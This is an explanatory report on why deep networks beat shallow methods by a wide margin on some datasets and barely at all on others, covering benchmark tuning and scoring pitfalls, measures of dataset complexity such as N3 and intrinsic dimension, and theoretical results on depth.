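# Dataset complexity and the accuracy gap between deep and shallow machine learning

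## Deep and shallow methods, and how to measure the gap between them

Supervised machine learning fits a rule to labeled examples, then applies the rule to new cases. Each example has an input, which is a list of numbers, and a label, such as a species, a diagnosis or a price. Predicting a category is called classification, and predicting a number is called regression. The algorithms for both can be roughly divided into deep and shallow methods. Deep learning trains neural networks with several layers, which learn intermediate features from the data. Shallow methods, most of them older, have no stacked learned layers. Deep networks are far more accurate than shallow methods on some datasets and barely better, or no better, on others. The size of the gap depends a lot on the properties of the data.

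In a classic dataset of 150 iris flowers, the petals of one species, setosa, are all shorter than 2 centimetres, and those of the other two species are all 3 centimetres or longer. A single cutoff at 2.5 centimetres separates setosa from the rest without error, and no network can improve on that. Deciding whether a colour photograph shows a cat or a dog is harder. If the photograph is 200 pixels on each side, the input is 120,000 numbers. Almost none of them is informative alone, and many of them change if the dog moves ten pixels to the left, even though the label stays the same. A useful rule has to respond to features such as ears and muzzles, which no single number in the input represents.

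### How five methods turn an input into a prediction

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total $z$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training searches for the weights that give the known labels high probability. A total of zero gives a probability of 50%, so the boundary between two classes is always a straight line for two inputs or a flat surface for more. Logistic regression learns no features, so if the answer depends on the product of two inputs, a person has to notice this and add the product as a new column.

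A kernel method compares a new case $x$ with stored training examples $x_i$. A function fixed in advance, the kernel $k(x, x_i)$, measures their similarity. The common Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, $\sum_i \alpha_i k(x, x_i)$, and training sets only the weights $\alpha_i$. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, described such machines as one layer of template matching with trained coefficients on top. The boundary can curve, but the kernel stays fixed, so a standard kernel method does not learn features. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the recursive feature machine, a kernel method that does learn features, without stacked layers. It fits a kernel model, measures the input directions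 along which the model's predictions change most, stretches the distance function along those directions and fits again. The first round usually treats all directions alike, as *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) explains.

A random forest consists of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single inputs ("is the petal longer than 2.5 centimetres?"), and each path ends in a leaf that holds the average label of the training examples that reached it. At every step, training picks the test that splits the examples into groups with the most uniform labels. A single tree is unstable because changing a few rows of the training data can change its tests. The forest therefore averages the predictions of hundreds of trees, each trained on a random resample of the rows and limited to a random subset of the inputs at each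 test.

Gradient-boosted trees also add up many trees, but build them in sequence. Suppose a flat sold for 340,000 euros and the model's first guess, the average price, is 300,000. The next tree trains on the leftover errors and might predict +30,000 for flats like this one. The model adds a fraction of that, say a tenth, to get 303,000, and another tree trains on the remaining errors. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common versions. Whether tree ensembles learn features depends partly on how "learning features" is defined. Training does decide which inputs matter and where to cut them, and *Representation Learning* (2012) treats the leaf that an input reaches as a code for that input. But every question in an ordinary tree refers to an original column, so no tree builds a new quantity out of several columns for later trees to reuse.

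A deep network does build such quantities. Its first layer computes many weighted sums of the input and passes each through a non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The second layer does the same to the first layer's outputs, and so on: $h_1 = \sigma(W_1x + b_1)$, $h_2 = \sigma(W_2h_1 + b_2)$. For classification into two classes, the last layer is in effect a logistic regression on the output of the layers below. Training computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce it. The representation of the input therefore changes to suit the target, which is called feature learning. For images, Bengio, in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, sketched a progression from edges to local shapes to parts of objects, with the low-level features shared among many categories.

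### Where "shallow" ends

Researchers draw the line between deep and shallow methods in different places. Bengio and LeCun counted a neural network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) as shallow, along with kernel machines. *Deep Learning for Human Affect Recognition* (2019) gives three or more layers of computation as a common cutoff for "deep", and Janiesch, Zschech and Heinrich (2021), in *Machine learning and deep learning*, found no exact boundary in the literature. In this report, the shallow methods are linear and logistic regression, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the closest training examples), kernel methods, single decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. Networks with one hidden layer are named as such and count as neither deep nor shallow. Tabular foundation models count as deep. These are networks pretrained on many tables,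 and they make predictions for a new table by taking its labelled rows as input.

The performance gap on a dataset is the test score of the best deep method minus that of the best shallow method, with both tuned. The spread is the highest score minus the lowest across a set of algorithms. The two can differ a lot. If logistic regression reaches 82%, a kernel method 88%, a random forest 90%, boosted trees 91% and a deep network 92%, the spread is 10 points and the performance gap is 1 point.

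### Tuning, and how a false gap arises

A model can memorise its training examples, so its score on them is a poor measure of how well it will perform on new data. Researchers therefore usually split the data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the weights or trees, and the validation set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers or the kernel width. They use the test set only at the end, to calculate the final score. Information can easily leak between these sets. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, lists some causes that look harmless: rescaling columns with averages from the whole dataset, selecting inputs before the split, or scoring many models on the same test set.

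Tuning means trying many settings and keeping the one with the best validation score. Cross-validation splits the training data into parts, holds out each part in turn for validation and averages the results, so the choice depends less on one lucky split. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tried one default and 200 random settings for most of the models in *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 tables with a public leaderboard. They scored each setting by cross-validation in eight parts and repeated the process on 9 to 30 test splits per dataset.

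Few comparisons in the literature are that thorough, and the most damaging shortcut is to tune one's own method and run the rival on default settings. Suppose the boosted trees in the example above reach only 88% untuned, and the random forest, also untuned, gets 87%. The gap grows from 1 point to 4, and the extra 3 points come from unequal tuning, not from the data. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) found that every model they examined on TabArena gains from tuning on most datasets. In the 2025 TabArena results, CatBoost led when each model used its single best setting, but neural networks led once Erickson and colleagues averaged several settings of each model.

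### Scores on one dataset

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. It is misleading when one class is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means every positive case scores above every negative one. Log loss, unlike AUC, depends on whether the probabilities themselves are right. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true class, so lower is better. The loss for a single case is 0.11 if the model gave the true class a probability of 90%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply.

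The usual score for regression is R squared. To compute it, divide the model's summed squared errors by those of a model that always predicts the average, then subtract the result from 1. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

Even with accuracy alone, the size of a gap depends on the arithmetic. Consider two invented datasets.

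| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Deep method's accuracy | 99% | 80% |
| Shallow method's accuracy | 97% | 60% |
| Gap in points | 2 | 20 |
| Shallow errors for each deep error | 3 | 2 |
| Extra shallow errors in 10,000 cases | 200 | 2,000 |
| Winner | deep | deep |

The gap in points is ten times as wide on B. The ratio of errors is higher on A, where the shallow method makes three times as many mistakes as the deep one, compared with twice as many on B. The gap in points is more useful to someone who pays a fixed price per mistake, because it gives the number of extra mistakes. But when the shallow method is already at 97%, no other method can beat it by more than 3 points, so a table of gaps in points will make depth look useless on every nearly solved dataset. The table should also give the error ratio in such cases. A count of wins shows no difference between A and B, because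 the deep method wins on both.

### Scores across many datasets

Benchmarks combine results from dozens of datasets, and since a log loss and a squared error have no common unit, they first have to put everything on one scale. One way is to rescale the errors on each dataset so that the best method gets 1 and a reference method gets 0. In the version that Tschalzev and colleagues describe, the reference is the median method and anything worse also gets 0:

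$$s = \max\left(0, \frac{e_{\text{median}} - e}{e_{\text{median}} - e_{\text{best}}}\right)$$

The rescaling hides the absolute size of the gap in error. If the best error is 10% and the median is 11%, a method with 10.5% error scores 0.5. If the best error is still 10% but the median is 40%, a method with 25% error gets the same score, although it trails the best method by 15 percentage points instead of half a point.

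Average rank orders the methods on each dataset and averages their positions, so it ignores the size of the differences in accuracy. The comparison between two methods can also depend on which others are included, as Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) showed with made-up accuracies in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* Algorithm A scores 50% on ten datasets and 80% on ten more, and B does the reverse, so they tie. Suppose three other algorithms are added. All three score between A and B on the first ten datasets, while on the other ten, two beat both A and B and the third scores below both. A's average rank is then 4 and B's is 2.5, where 1 is best. The difference between A and B is now significant under the standard test on average ranks, although their accuracies have not changed. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two algorithms being compared.

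Elo, a rating system from chess, treats each dataset as a match between every pair of methods. A 400-point lead corresponds to expected odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead to a chance of about 64%. Ratings from different papers can't be compared directly because the reference point is a convention. Erickson and colleagues set a default random forest at 1000, while *Seldon TFM family* (2026) sets a default XGBoost at 1000.

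Elo and average rank both favour models that perform consistently. Tschalzev and colleagues added a hypothetical model to the TabArena results that came sixth on every dataset, and it ranked first on both measures. Sixth place among 28 models means beating about four in five rivals on every dataset, and no real model is that consistent. A second hypothetical model came first on more than half the datasets and last on the rest, and it missed the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five measures. Favouring consistency is reasonable for someone who needs a safe default, but identifying the datasets on which one family of methods has a large advantage requires the per-dataset scores.

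### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that all algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if the score counts only cases outside the training set. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, there are as many possible problems on which the first does better as problems on which the second does.

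Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the reason with an example. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier mornings turned out. There are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, so its average error rate over the eight histories is one half. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general count. If each of $n$ possible inputs can have any of $k$ labels and the learner has seen the labels of $m$ inputs, $k^{n-m}$ labellings still fit the data, and they divide equally among the $k$ possible labels of any unseen input.

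The no-free-lunch result depends on averaging over all labellings as if they were equally likely. This assumes that past cases have no bearing on new ones, which would make learning impossible. Real datasets don't fit that assumption. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained networks to compress the labels of real tables and image collections. Most compressed to far below the length that random labels would need. Wolpert himself rejected the idea that algorithms are equivalent in practice, in a passage of his 1996 paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote.

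So the theorem does not imply that deep and shallow methods must perform equally well on average over real datasets, or that a method that does better on photographs must do worse on tables. Lones, among others, uses the theorem to support the common advice to try several models. The advice is good, but the theorem is an odd basis for it, because Wolpert's result also covers model selection. Over all possible problems, choosing the model with the best cross-validation score does no better than choosing the one with the worst. Trying several models helps only because real data have structure.

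Sterkenburg and Grünwald note a weaker statement that holds without the averaging. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Each algorithm therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others. Logistic regression favours straight boundaries, a Gaussian kernel favours similar answers for nearby inputs, trees favour cuts along single columns, and deep networks favour functions composed in layers. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses mathematically how an algorithm's ability to generalise depends on how closely its bias matches the problems that actually arise.

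## Ways to measure how complex a dataset is

Researchers need a way to describe datasets before they can say which biases suit which ones. They have proposed dozens of measures, and no single one is enough, because a dataset can be hard for unrelated reasons. Ho and Basu (2002), in *Complexity Measures of Supervised Classification Problems*, compared real classification tasks with randomly labelled points and found at least two independent factors that affect difficulty. They hoped such measures would also help people choose a classifier, which is harder than describing a dataset.

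*How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 22 measures, lists three sources of difficulty that Ho and Basu identified. The classes may be ambiguous. For example, if two patients have identical records and only one recovers, no algorithm can get both right. The data may be sparse, with too few rows to cover the space that the columns span. The boundary between the classes may also be complicated, so that even its shortest description is long. Sparsity and complicated boundaries are forms of complexity, while ambiguity is noise that sets the same upper limit on every algorithm's accuracy.

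### Seven measures and eight leaves

An example dataset contains eight leaves from two species. Species A leaves are one centimetre longer than they are wide, and species B leaves are one centimetre wider than they are long.

| Leaf | Width (cm) | Length (cm) | Nearest other leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 2 | B1 |
| A2 | 3 | 4 | B2 |
| A3 | 5 | 6 | B3 |
| A4 | 7 | 8 | B4 |
| B1 | 2 | 1 | A1 |
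| B2 | 4 | 3 | A2 |
| B3 | 6 | 5 | A3 |
| B4 | 8 | 7 | A4 |

Anyone who thinks of comparing length with width can sort these leaves perfectly. The standard measures give very different pictures of the task.

Fisher's discriminant ratio looks at one column at a time and divides the separation between the class averages by the scatter within the classes. For a column with overall mean $\mu$, and a class $c$ with $n_c$ rows and mean $\mu_c$, the version that Lorena and colleagues adopt is

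$$r = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}(x_i-\mu_c)^2}, \qquad F1 = \frac{1}{1+\max r}$$

where the maximum is over columns. The average width is 4 for species A, 5 for species B and 4.5 overall, so the numerator is $4(0.5)^2+4(0.5)^2=2$. Within each species the squared deviations are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the denominator is 40 and the ratio is 0.05. Length gives the same ratio. F1 is therefore 1/1.05, or 0.95, on a scale where 1 is the most complex.

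N3 is the leave-one-out error of the nearest-neighbour rule, meaning the share of cases the rule mislabels when it gives each one the label of the closest other case. In the space of width and length, leaf A1 is 1.4 centimetres from B1 and 2.8 from A2, so the rule wrongly labels it B. The rule mislabels all eight leaves in this way, so N3 is 1, the worst possible score.

L1 measures how poorly a linear model fits the data. A linear support vector machine finds the flat boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. A case on the right side of its margin has a penalty of zero, and any other case has a penalty that grows with its distance from that margin. If the average penalty is $S$, then $L1 = S/(1+S)$. The line where length equals width separates the leaves cleanly, so L1 is 0.

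The scores of 0.95 and 1 both result from weaknesses in the measures. F1 can detect a boundary only if it is a threshold on a single column, and the boundary between the species runs diagonally. Lorena and colleagues note this weakness and add that classes on two concentric spheres also get a high F1 although they are easy to separate. N3 fails because leaves of one species lie further from each other than from the boundary. L1 also has a weakness, since it is 0 whether the classes almost touch or are far apart.

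A checkerboard gives the opposite result. With many points in every square, nearly every point's closest neighbour shares its colour, so N3 is close to 0, but no straight line comes close to separating the colours. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) uses this case to check its complexity code.

T2 and T3 measure sparsity. T2 is the number of columns divided by the number of rows, which is 2/8, or 0.25, for the leaves. T3 replaces the number of columns with the number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance. Principal components are uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. For the leaves, overall size (width plus length) accounts for 95.2% of the variance, so one component is enough and T3 is 1/8, or 0.125. The discarded 4.8% is the difference between length and width, the only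 thing that distinguishes the species. T2 and T3 don't reflect this loss because they don't use the labels.

Class balance has two common measures. C1 is the entropy of the class proportions $p_c$, divided by its maximum, and C2 is based on an imbalance ratio:

$$C1 = -\frac{\sum_c p_c\ln p_c}{\ln K}, \qquad C2 = 1-\frac{1}{IR}, \qquad IR = \frac{K-1}{K}\sum_c\frac{n_c}{n-n_c}$$

for $K$ classes and $n$ rows. The leaves are balanced, so C1 is 1 and C2 is 0. With a 90:10 split, C1 falls to 0.47 and C2 rises to 0.78. Lorena and colleagues state that all their measures increase with complexity, but C1 as they print it does the reverse, so published values need checking for direction. Imbalance is also less harmful than its reputation suggests. Lorena and colleagues cite evidence that it does more damage when the classes overlap heavily, and *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (2025)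 cites a study that ranked noise as the most damaging factor, followed by overlap and then imbalance.

### Intrinsic dimension

Principal components are straight lines, so T3 overcounts dimensions when the data lie on a curve or a bent sheet. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. For example, each photograph of a clock with a single hand may contain thousands of pixels, but if only the hand moves, its angle determines all of them, so a collection of these photographs has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

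The usual estimator, by Levina and Bickel, works from the distances between neighbours. Around a point on a line, doubling the radius of a search doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a flat sheet the number goes up four times, and in $d$ dimensions $2^d$ times. In high dimensions, then, most neighbours lie at nearly the same distance. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $k$ neighbours is

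$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

Five neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give an estimate of 1.2, while five at distances of 10, 10.5, 11, 11.5 and 12 give 9.0. To get an estimate for a whole dataset, researchers commonly average the expression in brackets over all points and then invert the average.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tested this estimator on images whose dimension they could control. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture, and let only some of the numbers vary, which caps the pictures' dimension at the number that vary. For pictures of basenji dogs with ten varying numbers, the estimates settled around 10. The estimator was much less useful at higher dimensions. Using 10,000 pictures and 20 neighbours,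 it estimated a dimension of 28 when 32 numbers varied, 32 when 64 varied and 31 when all 128 varied. The pictures' true dimension may be lower than the cap, but having too few samples is also a likely cause of the low estimates.

Pope and colleagues then trained ResNet-18, a deep image network, to tell synthetic basenjis from synthetic beagles. Raising the count of free numbers from 16 to 128 increased the number of training pictures the network needed to reach a given error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side, while keeping that count fixed, made little or no difference. The number of recorded variables is therefore a poor predictor of how much data a deep network needs, at least when the extra variables are redundant.

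They also estimated the dimension of real image datasets, first for each whole dataset and then for random pairs of classes, with the images all at 32 by 32 pixels.

| Dataset | Content | Whole dataset, 3 to 20 neighbours | Pairs of classes, fewest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 7–13 | 7.5 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 9–19 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 13–26 | 11.4 |
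| ImageNet | larger photographs | 26–43 | 15.4 |

An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 numbers, so even an intrinsic dimension of 43 is a tiny fraction of that. On the pairs of classes, the amount of training data ResNet-18 needed mostly followed the order in the table. But several of the error curves crossed unexpectedly when training sets were small, and the difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was smaller than their dimensions would suggest. Pope and colleagues concluded that intrinsic dimension matters on real data, but that other properties do too.

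The absolute values are unreliable because they vary with the estimator. Of two alternative estimators, TwoNN gave 15 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, which reverses their order, and GeoMLE gave 96 for CIFAR-10. Noise in the images also raises the estimate. With random noise added to CIFAR-10 by Pope and colleagues, it rose to between 20 and 136, depending on the amount of noise, and the network generally needed more data. They trained only deep networks, so their results show how much data deep learning needs but not how large the performance gap between deep and shallow models is.

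Konz, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning*, repeated the analysis on seven collections of X-rays, MRI and CT scans, each with a two-class task such as detecting a haemorrhage. With 2,000 training images, accuracy fell by about 1.9 percentage points for each additional dimension, compared with 0.75 points for natural images. The scans generally had fewer dimensions than natural photographs but were harder to learn. For example, knee X-rays, with a dimension of 13, were harder than ImageNet, with a dimension of 43. Both slopes are rough estimates, because the radiology line was fitted to seven datasets and the natural-image line to four. Switching three of the radiology datasets to other diagnoses, with images from the same collections, lowered the average slope for ResNet-18 from 2.0 to 1.2 points.

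*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (Konz and Mazurowski, 2024) offers a partial explanation. It starts from a theoretical bound on the test loss that is proportional to $K N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. If the loss followed the bound exactly, halving it would take $2^d$ times as many images, or about a thousand times as many for $d=10$. The factor $K$, which Konz and Mazurowski call label sharpness, measures how similar two images can be and still have different labels. A small tumour changes the label of a breast scan but leaves most of the image the same, whereas images of a cat and a dog differ throughout. Measured sharpness was around $2.5\times10^{-4}$ for the radiology collections and $1\times10^{-4}$ for the natural-image collections.

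Konz and Mazurowski say they cannot be sure that sharpness causes the steeper slope. The sharpness estimate is also fragile. With two classes, it is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two sampled images with different labels, so a single mislabelled near-duplicate could determine it.

### Cruder proxies

One much simpler measure of complexity is the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and the best accuracy Pope and colleagues listed for it was lower (93.5% against 99.4%). But its estimated intrinsic dimension was also slightly lower (23 against 26, with 20 neighbours). The effect of having more classes is also hard to separate from the effect of sample size, because CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many images of each class.

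For tables, a common proxy for complexity is the shape of each column's distribution. Skewness is the average of $((x-\mu)/\sigma)^3$, where $\mu$ is the column's mean and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric column and large for one with a long tail to the right. A column has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Income is usually both skewed and heavy-tailed. A single billionaire shifts the average of their class in F1, and if N3 rescales income by its range, everyone else ends up at almost the same value. A decision tree avoids this problem because the ways it can split the rows depend only on their order, which stays the same when income is replaced with its logarithm. Skew is thus mostly a mismatch between a column and certain methods, and a simple transformation can often remove it without making the underlying task easier.

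Compressibility has a better theoretical basis. In principle, the complexity of a classification task is the length of the shortest program that produces the labels from the inputs. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so researchers use substitutes such as entropy. Rahane and Subramanian (2020), in *Measures of Complexity for Large Scale Image Datasets*, calculated the entropy of pixel brightness, texture and brightness gradients for four collections of road scenes. Mapillary Vistas, which is also the hardest of the four for deep networks that label every pixel, scored highest on all three measures. The ranking of the other three collections depended on the measure. Berkeley Deep Drive had the second-highest pixel entropy but the lowest gradient entropy, although the three lowest gradient averages (4.30, 4.35 and 4.38) differed far less than individual images did.

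A more basic flaw of entropy as a measure of complexity is that randomness raises it. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves its pixel entropy unchanged but destroys nearly everything a network could learn from it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses shuffled pixels as an example and proposes a separate measure for the learnable part. This measure, epiplexity, is the amount of information in the model that best compresses the data under a limit on computation. The paper estimates it roughly as the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss. The area is small for pure noise, because the loss barely falls, and for very repetitive data, because the loss drops almost at once. It is large only when the data contain patterns that take a long time to learn.

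### Calling a dataset hard because models fail on it

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, write that AI researchers commonly judge how difficult a dataset is by how far the best models fall short of human performance. *Measures of Geometrical Complexity in Classification Problems* (2005) notes that a low score can also come from a deficient algorithm or a mismatch between the algorithm and the task.

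Calling a dataset complex because shallow methods fail on it is particularly unhelpful for explaining performance gaps, because it makes it close to true by definition that deep networks do better on complex datasets. Some of the standard measures have a milder version of this problem. L1 and N3 are both based on shallow methods, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier respectively. It is therefore unsurprising if a deep network beats logistic regression on a dataset with a high L1. It would be more informative to find that boosted trees, which are not used to compute L1, also fall behind.

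*How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting* (2025) measures a dataset's linearity by dividing the test accuracy of a linear support vector machine by that of one with a Gaussian kernel. It estimates noise as the standard deviation of logistic regression's accuracy across five cross-validation folds. Of the datasets it examined, one on diabetes among Pima women has the highest noise estimate, at 0.041. But that dataset has only 768 rows, or about 150 per fold. For a model that is right 77% of the time, chance differences between folds of that size would produce a standard deviation of about 0.034, so most of the estimated noise could be due to the small sample.

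Ethayarajh and colleagues deal with the circularity by making it explicit. They define difficulty relative to a family of models $V$, as a lack of usable information:

$$I_V(X\to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y\mid X)$$

$H_V(Y)$ is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that the model family $V$ can achieve without seeing the inputs, and $H_V(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest it can achieve with them. Usable information is the difference, $H_V(Y) - H_V(Y\mid X)$. Encrypting film reviews preserves the information about whether each reviewer liked the film, but makes it unusable for an ordinary language model. The definition is sound, but it can't explain a performance gap between boosted trees and a deep network, because the difference in their usable information is that same gap expressed in bits.

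Their method also scores individual examples. Some of the hardest examples it found in two well-known language datasets, SNLI and CoLA, were mislabeled.

### Why N3 confuses noise with structure

Wrong labels raise N3, the leave-one-out error of the nearest-neighbour rule, by a predictable amount. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved that for every distribution of two-class data, the rule's expected error tends to $2E[\eta(1-\eta)]$ as the number of rows grows, where $\eta$ is the probability that a case with given inputs belongs to class 1. If each label in an otherwise clean task is flipped with probability $r$, the limit is $2r(1-r)$, because the rule is wrong when exactly one of the two labels, the case's own or its neighbour's, has been flipped. With 10% of labels flipped, N3 therefore approaches 18%, and no model can get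 below 10% error on new cases with the same noise.

A dataset with no noise can have the same N3. If rows are scattered at random along a single column, with an average of 2.8 rows per centimetre and a label that switches every centimetre, about 18% of the rows have their nearest neighbour across a label boundary. A model that found the repeating pattern would still make no errors.

| Two-class dataset | Error of best linear rule | N3 | Lowest possible error |
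|---|---|---|---|
| Eight leaves | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Large checkerboard, many points per square | about 50% | near 0% | 0% |
| Stripes, 2.8 rows per stripe | about 50% | 18% | 0% |
| Straight boundary, 10% of labels flipped | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Random labels | about 50% | about 50% | 50% |

N3 is the same for the stripes and for the straight boundary with flipped labels. On the stripes, one method could beat another by a wide margin. With the straight boundary, logistic regression can already reach the best possible accuracy, so a deeper model can't do better. Adding the linear error distinguishes these two datasets, but it would not clearly distinguish a checkerboard with only about one point per square from random labels, because both scores would be high in either case.

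Using more neighbours does not separate label noise from similarity between classes. In *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, Bae and Jeong (2026) took samples of 512 cases and averaged the share of mismatched labels over neighbourhoods of 1 to 22 neighbours. They then divided by the share expected under random labelling, so that random labels score 1. On MNIST digits, the score rises when labels are flipped at random, which adds noise, but also when the pair of digits being compared have more similar shapes, which adds none.

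Collecting more rows can help distinguish the stripes from the flipped labels. With ten times as many rows, N3 falls to about 2% on the stripes but stays at 18% with flipped labels. This check works well only in low dimensions, because the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, the same rate as in the bound that Konz and Mazurowski use. If the intrinsic dimension $d$ is 20, ten times as many rows bring the nearest neighbour only 11% closer, so N3 may hardly fall even if every label is correct.

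## Why depth helps on some kinds of complexity and not on others

In principle, a model could label the striped dataset perfectly. To do so, a method must be able to represent the striped rule with a model of reasonable size, and its training must find that rule from a limited number of rows. Depth can shrink the required model by a factor of thousands, but this doesn't help if training never finds the right weights.

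### Rules that only a deep network can represent compactly

The standard example is the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) builds it from three ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero:

$$T(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)\big)$$

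Feeding the output of one tent into another gives two teeth instead of one. The first tent's output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so the second tent's whole shape appears twice. Each further copy doubles the number of teeth. Twenty copies use 60 units in 40 layers and produce $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, straight pieces.

A network with one hidden layer only adds up the outputs of its units. Along a line, each ReLU unit bends once, so $h$ units give at most $h+1$ straight pieces. An exact copy of the 60-unit deep network therefore needs at least 1,048,575 units. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) shows more generally that adding a function with $k$ pieces to one with $l$ pieces gives at most $k+l$ pieces, while composing them can give $kl$.

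Boosted trees are also sums, so they have the same weakness. Suppose the task is to predict whether the sawtooth is above or below one half. The correct answer changes 1,048,576 times along the line. A boosted model with 1,000 trees of 32 leaves makes at most 31,000 cuts, so its prediction stays constant over long runs of teeth. Telgarsky (2016) proved a counting lemma in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* which implies that the model must be wrong throughout at least 47% of the stretches between changes, so it can do only slightly better than guessing.

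Telgarsky's main theorem extends the argument to any number of inputs. For every whole number $k$, there is a ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units that differs by at least 1/64, on average over the unit cube, from every ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units. For $k=20$, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network with a million units still can't approximate it. The bound for boosted trees is stronger. At $k=3$, the deep network has 93 units, and boosted trees with a total of 134 million nodes still can't approximate it. According to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), these results mirror older ones about Boolean circuits, where removing layers can also make the required size grow exponentially.

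The theorem requires only one hard function for each $k$, and the sawtooth is an extreme one. Each of its million pieces is so steep that moving the input by a millionth can take the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the advantage of depth disappears if networks are measured by the size of their weights instead of the number of units, because the weights have to be large at any depth. The construction is also sensitive to the height of the tents. If each tent is half as tall, its output never exceeds the input at which the next one peaks, and twenty copies produce a single tooth.

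Some evidence also suggests that ordinary tasks don't need a deep representation. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) trained networks with one hidden layer to mimic deep ones on speech sounds and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. These shallow networks reached accuracies that only deep models had reached before. So a shallow network could represent a good rule for both tasks, though the training methods of the time had not found one directly from the data. The paper suggested that depth may matter more for learning than for representation.

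### Deep rules that gradient descent cannot find

Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, makes small adjustments to the weights and works only if those adjustments measurably change the error. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) constructed tasks that a compact deep network can solve but for which small adjustments do not measurably change the error.

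One task uses the Cantor set. Its construction removes the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for $n$ levels. Positive examples come from the remaining pieces and negative examples from the gaps. A deep network only 10 units wide can separate the two without error, but a network with a single hidden layer needs a number of units that grows exponentially with $n$.

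The outcome of training depends on which gaps in the Cantor set the negative examples come from. If most come from the wide gaps made at the early levels, a rough rule already gets many cases right, and training can improve on it. If they all come from the narrowest gaps, training fails. A network with random starting weights has relatively few bends along the line, and the remaining pieces of the Cantor set are so short that almost certainly no bend falls inside one, so the network's output is a straight line on each piece. The negatives sit in the middle third of the piece with positives on both sides, so tilting the line helps on one side exactly as much as it hurts on the other. The average gradient is therefore zero, and the error stays at 50% however deep the network is.

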